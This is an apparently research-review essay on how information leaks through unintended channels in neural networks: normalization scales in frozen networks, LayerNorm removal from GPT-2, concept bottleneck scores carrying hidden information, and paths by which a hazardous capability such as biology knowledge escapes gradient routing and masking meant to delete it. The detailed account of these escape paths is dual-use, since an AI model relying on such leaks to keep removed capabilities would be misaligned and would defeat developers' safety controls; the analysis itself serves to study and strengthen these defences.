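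Only γ and β changed during training, so the improvement over chance must come from them, and the causal claim does not depend on inference from a repair. The experimenters deliberately froze every other parameter, so the network did not evade anything by using these two.

The result shows how much γ and β can hold when nothing else is trained, which may be far more than they hold in ordinary networks. When Frankle and colleagues trained everything except γ and β, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 0.5 to 2 percentage points in the same family of networks and did not fall at all in another. Fully trained small networks with the same number of trainable parameters also did better than the large networks with random weights, by 5 to 10 points at best.

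Freezing a region's weights to keep a capability out of it leaves a usable channel open if the normalization scales and shifts remain trainable. It is uncertain how usable that channel would be in a language model, because Frankle and colleagues tested only image networks with BatchNorm.

### Taking LayerNorm out of language models

Most of LayerNorm is easy to remove from a trained model. An engineer can fold the mean subtraction, scaling and shifting into the neighbouring weights. The division by the standard deviation, σ, is harder to remove because σ is different for every token.

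Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced σ with a constant equal to its average over a batch of text. When they did this all at once throughout GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family of language models, the models broke beyond repair. They then removed one LayerNorm at a time, fine-tuning the model for a few steps after each removal. They started with the LayerNorms that feed the MLP layers, then removed those that feed the attention layers, and finally the one before the unembedding. An extra loss term encouraged σ to stay similar across positions, so that a constant could replace it well.

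This worked at all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the loss on held-out text from the fine-tuning dataset. The models that kept their LayerNorms had the same amount of fine-tuning.

| Model | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | +0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | +0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | +0.014 |
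| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | +0.025 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. Two other papers report similar success. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) faded out all of GPT-2's internal LayerNorms with a single gate that closed gradually. It kept the final LayerNorm and reached losses in the same range as Baroni and colleagues did. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalizations from another model of GPT-2's scale so that a solver could check explanations of its circuits, and reports that the loss rose by only 0.0087. That figure compares the result with the model before 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, so the extra training may hide some of the increase caused by the removal. Measured the same way, GPT-2 Small's loss fell below its original 3.101 after LayerNorm was removed.

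Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling", but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that a model can learn to work without it. The original models did depend on LayerNorm, since removing it all at once broke them, and fine-tuning changed how they worked. In an ordinary GPT-2 model, the vector for the first token in a text grows to nearly ten times the length of the others, and LayerNorm evens this out. In the models without LayerNorm, the first token's vector stayed about as long as the rest, so the weights were now doing part of what LayerNorm had done.

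Fine-tuning did not restore another function of LayerNorm. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 contains "confidence neurons", which have large outgoing weights but hardly favour any next token over another. Like StyleGAN's droplet, they work by changing the divisor. They write to directions in the residual stream that the unembedding nearly ignores, which increases σ, so the final LayerNorm divides everything else in the stream by a larger number. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, which gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If σ doubles, the logits become 1 and 0 and the probabilities 73% and 27%, so the model is less confident but ranks the tokens in the same order.

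Baroni and colleagues tested this by ablating the neurons with and without the channel. In the original GPT-2 Medium, mean ablation of the top three neurons reduced the spread of the model's predictions (their entropy) by over 3% and changed the loss by 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, the same ablation had no measurable effect, although the neurons' weights kept their distinctive pattern. GPT-2's training did not restrict how the model could regulate its confidence, so this is an unplanned use of normalization rather than an evasion. The explanation is better tested than the one for the droplets.

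Neurons of this kind are easy to miss with tools that treat σ as fixed. One such tool, direct logit attribution, estimates how much each component adds to a token's logit. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, its estimates were off by an average of 49% of the size of the true effects. Without LayerNorm the error was zero, because every step from the component to the logit is then linear. Removing LayerNorm did not improve the accuracy of attribution patching, a fast approximation to copying activations between inputs. Its errors seem to come from other nonlinear parts of the model, though people had often blamed LayerNorm.

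Average loss is also a poor measure of how a model handles unusual inputs. On 10,000 samples from the Pile, a broader collection of text, GPT-2 XL's mean loss was 2.44 with LayerNorm and 130.22 without it, although the medians were close, at 1.01 and 1.09. Three samples caused nearly all of the difference. They contained characters or sequences, such as tabs in computer code, that did not occur in the fine-tuning data, and the loss on some tokens was in the millions. Unlike a constant divisor, LayerNorm limits the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding for any input.

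GPT-2's designers did not try to make its neurons readable, so its training put no special pressure on features to pass through normalization, whereas SoLU's training may have. Fine-tuning a SoLU model with its extra LayerNorm replaced by a constant divisor would test more directly whether the hidden features depend on that LayerNorm.

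## How do concept scores carry more than the named concepts?

Normalization came to carry information though no one designed it to. Leakage can also happen inside the designated component. A concept bottleneck model computes its answer from a short list of scores, each named after a concept that people understand. Each score can be accurate for its concept and still carry much other information.

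### How a concept bottleneck works

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) took an ordinary image network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and added a loss that pushes each unit towards the label for its concept. The first half of the network, g, turns an input x into concept scores g(x). The second half, f, computes the answer, f(g(x)), from those scores alone.

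One of their tasks was to grade the severity of knee arthritis in 36,369 x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. Another was to identify the species in 11,788 bird photographs, with 200 possible species and 112 yes/no concepts such as "has a red wing". They compared three ways of training:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, and f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The two halves meet only at test time.
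- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces.
- **Joint:** both halves learn together, by minimizing the sum over training examples of

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here L_Y is the loss on the answer y, L_C is the loss on each concept label cⱼ, and λ sets the weight on the concept losses. With λ near zero, this is ordinary network training, and with a very large λ it approaches sequential training. Errors in the answer change how the network computes its concept scores only in joint training.

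Readability seemed to have little effect on accuracy. On the x-rays, the joint model's typical error was 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of test images, the ordinary network 17.5%, and the independent and sequential models about 24%. The joint model's concept predictions for the birds were wrong only 3.1% of the time on average.

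People can check that each score predicts its concept, but they want to conclude that the answer depends only on the concepts. A radiologist could then read the reasons for a grade and correct any that are wrong.

### What a fraction can encode

A yes/no value carries at most one bit of information. If the second half of the network can distinguish 100 levels of a score between 0 and 1, that score can carry up to log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Identifying one of 200 bird species takes log₂(200), or about 7.6 bits, so two such scores could be enough, whatever concepts they are named after.

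Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs, in equal numbers, using only the concept "has fur". The true label is "yes" for every animal, so the label cannot help tell them apart. The table below compares giving every animal a score of 0.97 with giving cats 0.97 and dogs 0.91. The losses are cross-entropy, which for a "yes" is minus the natural logarithm of the score.

| | Every animal 0.97 | Cats 0.97, dogs 0.91 |
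|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy, counting 0.5 and above as "yes" | 100% | 100% |
| Concept loss | 0.030 | 0.062 |
| Accuracy on cat or dog | 50% | up to 100% |
| Loss on cat or dog | 0.693 | close to 0 |

The second half of the network only has to treat scores above 0.94 as "cat". Turning such a small gap into a confident answer takes a large weight, as it did for the toy neuron that escaped an activation penalty, and the loss doesn't penalize that weight. The code adds 0.032 to the concept loss and removes up to 0.693 from the loss on the answer, so joint training favours the code unless λ is above about 22. If dogs scored 0.96 instead of 0.91, λ would have to be above about 130.

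*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a form of leakage that uses two concepts. The first half of the network scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the second half compares the two scores to tell cats from dogs.

### Answers better than the concepts allow

The experiments that showed this are several years old and used small networks or standard image classifiers. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) retrained the x-ray models with a single concept at a time. For comparison, they predicted severity from the true label of that concept. If the bottleneck worked, none of the retrained models should do much better than that prediction. The table gives the typical error, with the one-concept figures averaged over the ten concepts.

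| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept labels | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With one concept, the joint model did far better than that concept should allow, and almost as well as it did with ten. The single score must have carried much of what the network had learned about severity.

Leakage doesn't need an incentive, as a second team showed soon after Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the other two kinds of training provide none. In both kinds, g never receives feedback about the answer, yet the sequential models still had a slightly lower average error than the true labels.

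In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a sequential model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They removed every four and five from the data, so the model's two concept labels, "is a four" and "is a five", were always "no". Those labels alone would allow at most 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%.

Their explanation is that a concept score reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Two inputs on the same side of the boundary get different scores if one is closer to it, so the scores preserve some of the layout of the data. The "is a four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the digit images varied most, and position along that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. This explanation fits the experiment a little awkwardly,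 because a network that has seen only "no" examples has no way to learn where the boundary lies.

Another of their experiments avoids that problem. They used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and made meaningless concepts by cutting the space of possible images in two at random. They labeled each image by which side of the cut it was on. They then predicted whether the digit was odd or even from either yes/no concepts or soft scores, averaging over ten runs.

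| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes/no values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The gap between the columns measures what the soft scores add, and it grows from 3 to 14 percentage points. In the left column, a hundred meaningless yes/no values still predict the answer fairly well, because many coarse measurements of an image together describe it in some detail. A concept's usefulness to a model is therefore poor evidence that the concept is related to the answer.

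Leakage is greater when a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. They gave a jointly trained model only two concepts, the signs of the first two numbers. Those signs determine the answer when they agree, which happens half the time, and otherwise the model must guess. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75%, although the paper gives roughly 83%. The best possible area under the ROC curve (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking) is 0.875, but the model scored 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, although the numbers were independent.

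The team added a third unit with no assigned concept to give the network somewhere else to put the missing information. The unit did not reliably learn the third sign, and the two named scores still carried some information about it. Concept whitening, which makes the concept representations uncorrelated, did not prevent leakage either. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and the team could predict each concept from the units assigned to the others.

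Concept scores also seem to depend on the wrong parts of an image. Margeloiu and colleagues applied saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output, to the bird models. The score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the score for leg colour did not depend on the legs. This is weaker evidence of leakage than the accuracy results, because the researchers doubted that saliency methods suit these models, and the independent model, which had no reason to encode the species, gave similar maps. A simpler explanation is that every training photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so a network that recognizes the species from any part of the bird can work out its leg colour.

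### What happens when someone corrects a concept

Leakage does the most practical harm when people try to correct the model. In the cat and dog example, suppose someone looks at a photograph of a dog, sees a score of 0.91 for "has fur", and sets it to 1 because the dog does have fur. The second half of the network treats anything above 0.94 as "cat", so its answer changes from "dog" to "cat".

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted scores with true labels, which usually helped. For the x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent models had the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct. But the corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model that put little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01). Havasi and colleagues later found that sequential and joint models got worse quickly as more concepts were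 corrected, and still made mistakes when every concept was right.

Leakage would explain these failures, because correcting a score erases any other information it carried. Koh and colleagues gave another explanation. The second half of a sequential or joint model trains only on predicted scores, so it may handle exact true values badly. Their bird models made this problem worse by passing on logits, which have no value that means exactly "yes", so the team had to substitute extreme values from the training data. When they passed on probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

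That result fits both explanations, because converting a logit to a probability can also destroy leaked information. In a synthetic task by Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concept labels allowed an accuracy of 74.5%. A sequential model reached 95.9% with unrestricted scores and 89.5% when a sigmoid kept them between 0 and 1. A failed correction therefore suggests leakage but doesn't prove it.

### Closing the channel, and what it costs

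The obvious fix is to round each concept score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on datasets whose concepts had no bearing on the answer. The paper reports high accuracy with unrounded scores and near 50% with rounded ones, as expected when the concepts are irrelevant. But rounding also discards the model's uncertainty about a concept. To keep some of that uncertainty, the paper's method runs the concept predictor many times with random neurons switched off, rounds each result, and averages them. Averaging without rounding seemed to bring some leakage back.

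Havasi and colleagues identified two causes for why models with hard (yes/no) concepts are usually less accurate than models with soft scores, and proposed a fix for each.

One cause is that most concept predictors treat the concepts as independent given the input. Suppose an unclear image shows an animal that is equally likely to have fur or scales, but never both. A predictor that separately gives each concept a 50% chance will produce "both" a quarter of the time and "neither" a quarter of the time. A soft model can learn that two scores of 0.5 mean exactly one of the two, but a hard model doesn't receive those scores. An autoregressive concept predictor solves this by predicting the concepts in order and taking earlier predictions into account, so it can rule out scales after predicting fur.

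They tested this on the bird data and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The hard models learned to predict the answer from true concept labels. At test time, the models drew 200 sets of yes/no concepts according to the predicted probabilities and averaged the resulting answers. The difference between a probability of 0.91 and one of 0.97 then only changes how often the model draws a "yes", which makes it hard to use for passing extra information.

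| Model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: answer right | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

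Models with plain hard concepts were about three percentage points less accurate on the birds than the best soft model. The autoregressive predictor reduced that gap to one point, and it had the best accuracy on the hospital records. The comparison on the birds isn't quite even, because the hard models predicted the answer with a two-layer network and the soft models used a single linear layer.

The soft model with λ = 0.01 got all 112 bird concepts right in only one image in a thousand, yet named the species correctly 82% of the time. Havasi and colleagues overstate the case when they say this is possible only if the concepts leak, because a single wrong concept counts as a failure, and the other 111 may still be enough to identify the bird. With the same λ, Koh and colleagues had measured an average concept error of just 3.1%, so someone who checked only the average would think nothing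 was wrong with the scores. The failed corrections are better evidence of a problem.

The other cause of lost accuracy is an incomplete list of concepts. To address this, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel, a set of unnamed yes/no units that learn what the named concepts miss. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel might interfere with corrections, since it could carry information about the concept being corrected. In Havasi and colleagues' tests, corrections worked about as well as before, except when only one or two groups of bird concepts had been corrected. Users can also average out the side channel to get an answer based on the named concepts alone.

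When Mahinpei and colleagues added an extra unit, the named scores still carried information beyond their concepts. Their result probably differs because their named scores were still soft. An extra unit helps only if the named scores can no longer carry the additional information themselves.

These repairs take more computation. On the hospital records, the autoregressive model took about seven times as long to train as a soft model, and about 19 times as long with the side channel. On the birds, both versions took between five and six times as long. Training time here is time per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs, and the timings are approximate because the team did not control for other work on the same machines.

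### Measuring leakage, and when it might be useful

Havasi and colleagues also proposed a completeness score for a set of concepts. It uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits that knowing A reveals about B on average:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

This score is the information that the true concepts c contain about the answer y, as a fraction of the information that c and the input x contain together. It is 0 for the cats and dogs, because the photograph determines the answer and "has fur" doesn't help to predict it. A low score means that a soft model could predict y much better by leaking, but doesn't show whether it does leak. Leakage is also possible when the score is 1. Both full datasets scored 1, and corrections still failed on them in the soft models trained sequentially or jointly.

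More recent measures examine the scores themselves. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, by Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), sets out two definitions from this work. Let Cᵢ be the true label of a concept and Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it. There is task leakage if

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

so that the representation reveals more about the answer Y than the true concept does. There is inter-concept leakage if

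I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

so that it reveals more about some other concept Cⱼ than the true label would. In the cat and dog example the true label carries 0 bits about the species and the score carries 1 bit, so there is one bit of task leakage. With real models researchers can only estimate these quantities, since the representations are continuous and often have many dimensions.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also takes an information-theoretic approach. It treats leakage as a kind of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a pattern that happens to predict the answer in its training data. Espinosa Zarlenga prefers to distinguish leakage from shortcut learning, because shortcuts occur in all deep networks and already have their own remedies.

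Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. The usual concept loss trains a unit to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. They add a penalty on any information in the unit beyond what is needed to predict its concept. Unlike rounding, this targets the extra information directly and keeps the representation continuous. In the cat and dog example, such a penalty would push the two scores together, because the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 has nothing to do with fur.

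Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that removing all leakage may be the wrong aim. Concept labels are expensive, and people can rarely list in advance every concept a task will need. If nobody labelled "has scales", a model that may use only the named concepts will struggle to recognize reptiles. On the bird data, models that limit task leakage lost more accuracy than others as he reduced the number of concepts. He calls leakage benign if it fills such gaps without interfering with corrections, and proposes training models to give the right answer when all their concepts are set to their true values. This would directly address the mismatch that Koh and colleagues suspected, because the second half of the network would receive corrected concepts during training.

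This is a good case for leaky models when people want accurate answers that improve when they correct a concept, but it is less convincing when people want to know the reasons for an answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete set of concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. But although such a model predicts less accurately, its predictions still follow from the concepts it shows. A leaky model that recognizes reptiles without a concept for scales may be right more often, but its listed concepts leave out the reason.

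He also accepts that leaked information could make corrections less reliable when the inputs differ from the training data, and that shortcuts could lead to unfair or fragile models, but he treats shortcuts as a problem of deep learning in general. Even if the problem is general, it still matters to a hospital that moves a model to a new x-ray machine, because the concept scores could look as accurate as before while the hidden part of the signal had changed.

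## By what paths does a capability escape the region it was routed to?

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, limits which weights a training example can change, whereas a concept bottleneck limits what a network's answer can depend on. If texts about viruses update only one small region, an engineer should be able to delete that region and leave a model with little ability in virology. But that ability can still develop outside the region even when the gradient masks work as specified, because some weights have no mask, some examples have no label, and the region's output affects how the rest of the network learns.

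### Masking the backward pass

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, works backwards from the loss. For each node in the network, such as a neuron, it adds up contributions from every later node that uses the neuron's output. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a number α, which the designer can set differently for each example:

D(v) = Σᵤ α(v→u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v

D(v) is the routed derivative of the loss with respect to the output of node v. The sum is over the nodes u that take v's output as an input, and D equals 1 at the loss. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks the gradient along its connection, so weights further upstream receive gradient only through other connections.

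Nobody sets α for each connection by hand. Cloud and colleagues applied their masks with one line of code:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

The variable `act` holds a layer's activations. `detach()` returns the same numbers but makes backpropagation treat them as constants. The two terms always add up to `act`, so the mask doesn't change the output. The gradient passes through where the mask is 1 and stops where it is 0.

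Expand, Route, Ablate is a procedure for removing a capability from a model. One test used a model with 28 million parameters and a set of children's stories. The forget data were all stories containing "forest", "tree", "woodland" or their plurals, about a fifth of the total. The Expand step adds new, randomly initialized neurons to the target layers. The Route step trains the whole model from scratch, but on selected tokens in the forget stories it lowers the learning rate of the target layers' original neurons. The rate can be negative, which pushes those neurons away from predicting the token. The Ablate step deletes the added neurons, then trains the model briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

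This procedure lets non-target layers learn from the forget stories as usual, and target layers do the same on unselected tokens. In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the team routed just 20 virology-related tokens to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. In the sentence "The virus enters the cell by binding to a receptor", routing would apply to "virus" and "cell" but not to "binding" or "receptor".

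### One forget example in a small network

Even a masked layer has a gap. Suppose a token's embedding is a single number e, which feeds two hidden neurons, one for retain data and one for forget data. The output is

y = v_r · ReLU(w_r · e) + v_f · ReLU(w_f · e) + b

The up-projection has weights w, the down-projection has weights v, and b is a bias. Initially b is 0 and everything else is 1, so the output is 2. A labelled forget example has a target of 3. The table shows how much each weight grows after one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1.

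| Weight | Ordinary training | Activation gradients masked | Parameter gradients masked, projections shared | Parameter gradients masked throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, e | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Into the retain neuron, w_r | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Out of the retain neuron, v_r | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Output bias, b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Into the forget neuron, w_f | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
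| Out of the forget neuron, v_f | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output after deleting the forget neuron | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

Before training, the network would have output 1 with its forget neuron deleted. Any value above 1 in the last row is progress on the forget example that remains after deletion.

The second column of numbers corresponds to the line of code above. The mask stops the gradient at the retain neuron's activation, so the forget example doesn't update w_r. But v_r comes after that activation, and its gradient is the output error multiplied by the activation, which is still 1. The forget example therefore changes how the rest of the network uses the retain neuron, although it can't change when that neuron fires.

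The mask also halves the embedding's update, because it closes one of the two routes back to e. It therefore distorts upstream learning but doesn't prevent it. In a real transformer, the residual stream would carry some of the gradient around the MLP, directly to the embedding.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, closed the gap in the down-projection by masking parameter gradients. Their method, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), computes all gradients normally, then sets those of the retain parameters to zero before the optimizer updates the weights. This gives the last column of the table.

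In every transformer block, SGTM assigns a few attention heads and MLP neurons to the forget data, together with the weights that lead into and out of them. All other parameters count as retain parameters. Training uses three groups of examples:

| Examples | Forward pass | Backward pass | Forget parameters | Retain parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Normal | Retain gradients set to zero | Change | Stay fixed |
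| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | Change | Change |
| Labelled retain | Forget parameters set to zero | Normal | Stay fixed | Change |

Labelled retain examples need no gradient mask. When the forget neurons are off, their activations are zero, so their outgoing weights get no gradient. The outgoing weights are also zero, so no gradient flows back to the incoming weights.

The retain weights can adapt to the forget region's output even when no gradient crosses a mask. Suppose the right output on some ordinary text is 2, and the forget region contributes 0.5. The retain weights will learn to supply the other 1.5, so deleting the region leaves the output 0.5 short. What the retain weights learn therefore depends partly on what the region learned from forget data. Switching the region off for ordinary text during training teaches the network to work without it.

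Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found this problem when they tried strict masking without switching anything off. To confine verbatim memorization, they trained a model on 20,000 children's stories seen once and 100 stories seen 128 times each. In the MLP layers, the repeated stories updated only "memorization" neurons, and the stories seen once updated only "generalization" neurons. Deleting the memorization neurons made the model worse on new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. They also proved that, in a two-layer linear network, deleting the memorization neuron does not recover the network that training without the memorized example would have produced.

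SGTM only partly addresses this adaptation. Most of its training examples are unlabelled and run with the forget region on, so the retain weights can still come to depend on that region during most of training.

### What remains open under a strict mask

**Embeddings.** By default, SGTM counts embeddings as retain parameters, so labelled forget examples can't change them. But in one experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories to remove the Spanish. They let both languages update the embeddings because Spanish uses many tokens that English doesn't.

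In the two-neuron network above, sharing only the embedding would leave an output of 1.20 after deletion, the same as sharing the projections, because the embedding e would rise from 1 to 1.2 and the retain neuron would pass the whole increase on to the output. Embeddings also leave a lot of room for leakage, since they make up about two fifths of the bilingual model's parameters, based on its published dimensions.

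**Normalization.** Shilov and colleagues share no parameters by default except, according to a footnote, the trainable parameters of the normalization layers. The largest model they trained has 254 million parameters, of which about 68,000 would be in these layers if each block has the usual two LayerNorms. Frankle and colleagues showed that image networks can learn a good deal by training only their normalization scales and shifts. Freezing the normalization parameters on forget examples would show whether they contribute to leakage here.

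**Unlabelled forget examples.** A mask applies only to labelled examples. Cloud and colleagues treated unlabelled forget stories as retain data, and in SGTM unlabelled forget examples update every weight. Absorption can limit this leak, because unlabelled examples tend to be learned in a region that has already trained on similar labelled ones. Absorption can't help when a forget example is wrongly labelled as retain data, because SGTM then switches off the forget region and the example updates only the retain weights.

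A capability can escape its region when the retain data teach the same skill. Before routing anything, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress and reconstruct images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4. Its compressed codes also allowed accurate reconstruction of the digits 5 to 9, which it had never seen. Masking forget examples can't prevent this, and neither can removing them from training, because the network can learn the skill without them.

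### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues compared several kinds of masking by training the 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They assigned each article the topic that scored highest among the 64 in Wikipedia's topic classifier. The forget data were the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They put a random 10% of the other articles in the labelled retain group and left the remaining 90% unlabelled.

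These labels are imperfect in a realistic way. An article about malaria might be classed as medicine but still explain the life cycle of a parasite. Training on that biology can update the whole model if the article is in the unlabelled group, but only the weights that survive deletion if it is in the retain group.

The forget region had one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each of the 16 blocks. In total, it had about 4.2 million parameters, or 1.7% of the model. The team compared SGTM with two filters that remove articles before training. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained on the remaining articles for as many steps as the other models.

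After training, the researchers fitted an extra bias for each token's logit. Without these biases, deletion could have raised the loss on biology merely by making biological words far too improbable.

They judged each method by its loss on biology at a given loss on other subjects. Holding the other loss fixed matters because a model that has learned little of anything will also be bad at biology. The table shows the resulting ranking.

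| Method | What labelled forget examples can change outside the region | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original gradient routing | Down-projections and any layers without masks | Ended near the weakly filtered model at 20% of training, on both losses |
| Activation masking (retain neurons off during forget examples) | Down-projections | Trade-off like the weak filter's, but needed more compute |
| SGTM with shared projections | MLP and attention output projections | Lower final loss on other subjects than SGTM, but a worse trade-off than SGTM and both filters |
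| SGTM with shared attention and projections | All attention weights and MLP down-projections | The same |
| SGTM | Normalization parameters only | Best trade-off |

Comparing the two shared versions of SGTM with the strict version best isolates the effect of the open paths, because the versions differ only in which weights the mask covers. Letting biology articles update more of the network helped the model learn other subjects, presumably because those articles also teach ordinary English, but it improved its knowledge of biology more.

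The result for the original method is harder to interpret. Its masks affected only the 3.7% of tokens in biology articles, yet by the end of training it had only reached the level the weakly filtered model reached after a fifth of its training. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to the disruption of backpropagation. Poorly chosen settings may also have contributed, because every method used the same region, and Cloud and colleagues had warned that their method was sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask weights.

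SGTM also had a better trade-off than the filters when the team removed articles on the military and warfare, so its advantage isn't specific to biology.

### The price of strict masking

Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve relating loss to training compute. They used the curve to convert each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38% less compute.

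| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | −15% | 5% or 6% |

The paper gives both figures for SGTM's penalty on general knowledge and attributes the penalty to the compute used by the masking operations. But the penalty is calculated from the final loss, so it measures lost learning rather than extra running time. The filtered models did better on general subjects than an ordinary model because they trained on more non-biology text in place of the biology that was removed. Compared with the weak filter, SGTM therefore lost about 14% of the effective compute for general knowledge, not 5%.

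On biology, SGTM's compute penalty after deletion was 99%, compared with 95% and 96% for the two filters. But SGTM's penalty was already 85% before deletion, meaning that with the forget region intact, the model knew about as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. The model never learned much of the biology that deletion appears to have removed, because labelled biology articles could train only 1.7% of its weights.

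This is a serious drawback for a developer who wants to offer the full model to trusted users and the reduced one to everyone else, though not for one who only wants a model without the capability. To serve both groups of users, Shilov and colleagues tried a looser setting. They let biology articles update the embeddings and the MLP down-projections, enlarged the region to 256 neurons per block and increased the share of labelled retain data. The penalty on biology fell to 30% before deletion and 88% after it. The reduced model then performed as well on biology as an ordinary one trained with 12% of the compute, compared with 1% under strict masking. Because several settings changed at once, we can't tell how much of that increase came through the embeddings or the down-projections.

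### Methods that share weights on purpose

Strict masking made Ghosal and colleagues' model worse at new stories even before they deleted anything. Repeated stories made up 39% of the stories the model saw during training, and the generalization neurons learned nothing from them. In response, the researchers let all data update the shared weights.

Their replacement, Memorization Sinks, reserves some MLP neurons as sinks, 30% of them in the main small-scale test. Each training text has an identifier that switches on only a fixed subset of the sinks. The other MLP neurons and the attention layers are always on and learn from every text. After training, the engineer deletes all the sinks.

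This design doesn't prevent the shared neurons from memorizing a text. Ghosal and colleagues expect training on other texts to overwrite this memorization before the text is repeated. The sinks for that text are mostly off in the meantime, so they keep what they learned, and the shared neurons have less to learn at the next repetition. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated texts and the loss on new ones, so some memorization probably remained in the shared weights.

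The SGTM variant with shared attention closely resembles this design, and it removed biology knowledge less effectively than strict masking. The two results are compatible. Further training tends to erase one text's exact wording from shared weights, because that wording does not help predict other texts, but it reinforces facts about cells, which recur across thousands of articles.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) makes the amount of sharing adjustable. Its method, GRAM, adds a small MLP module to every layer for each restricted subject. The embeddings, attention, normalization and main MLP form a shared core. A batch of virology text always updates the virology module but updates the core only with a chosen probability. Raising that probability makes the model better at virology but weakens the separation. On some batches of general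 text, GRAM also switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it. Unlabelled batches run with every module on and update the core and all the modules.

Sharing did less harm in a model with 800 million parameters than the Wikipedia results might suggest. Half the batches from each restricted subject updated the core, yet deleting the modules left the model about as weak on those subjects as models trained on filtered data. However, the four restricted subjects together added only 1% to the general training data, so the core was trained on little of that material either way.

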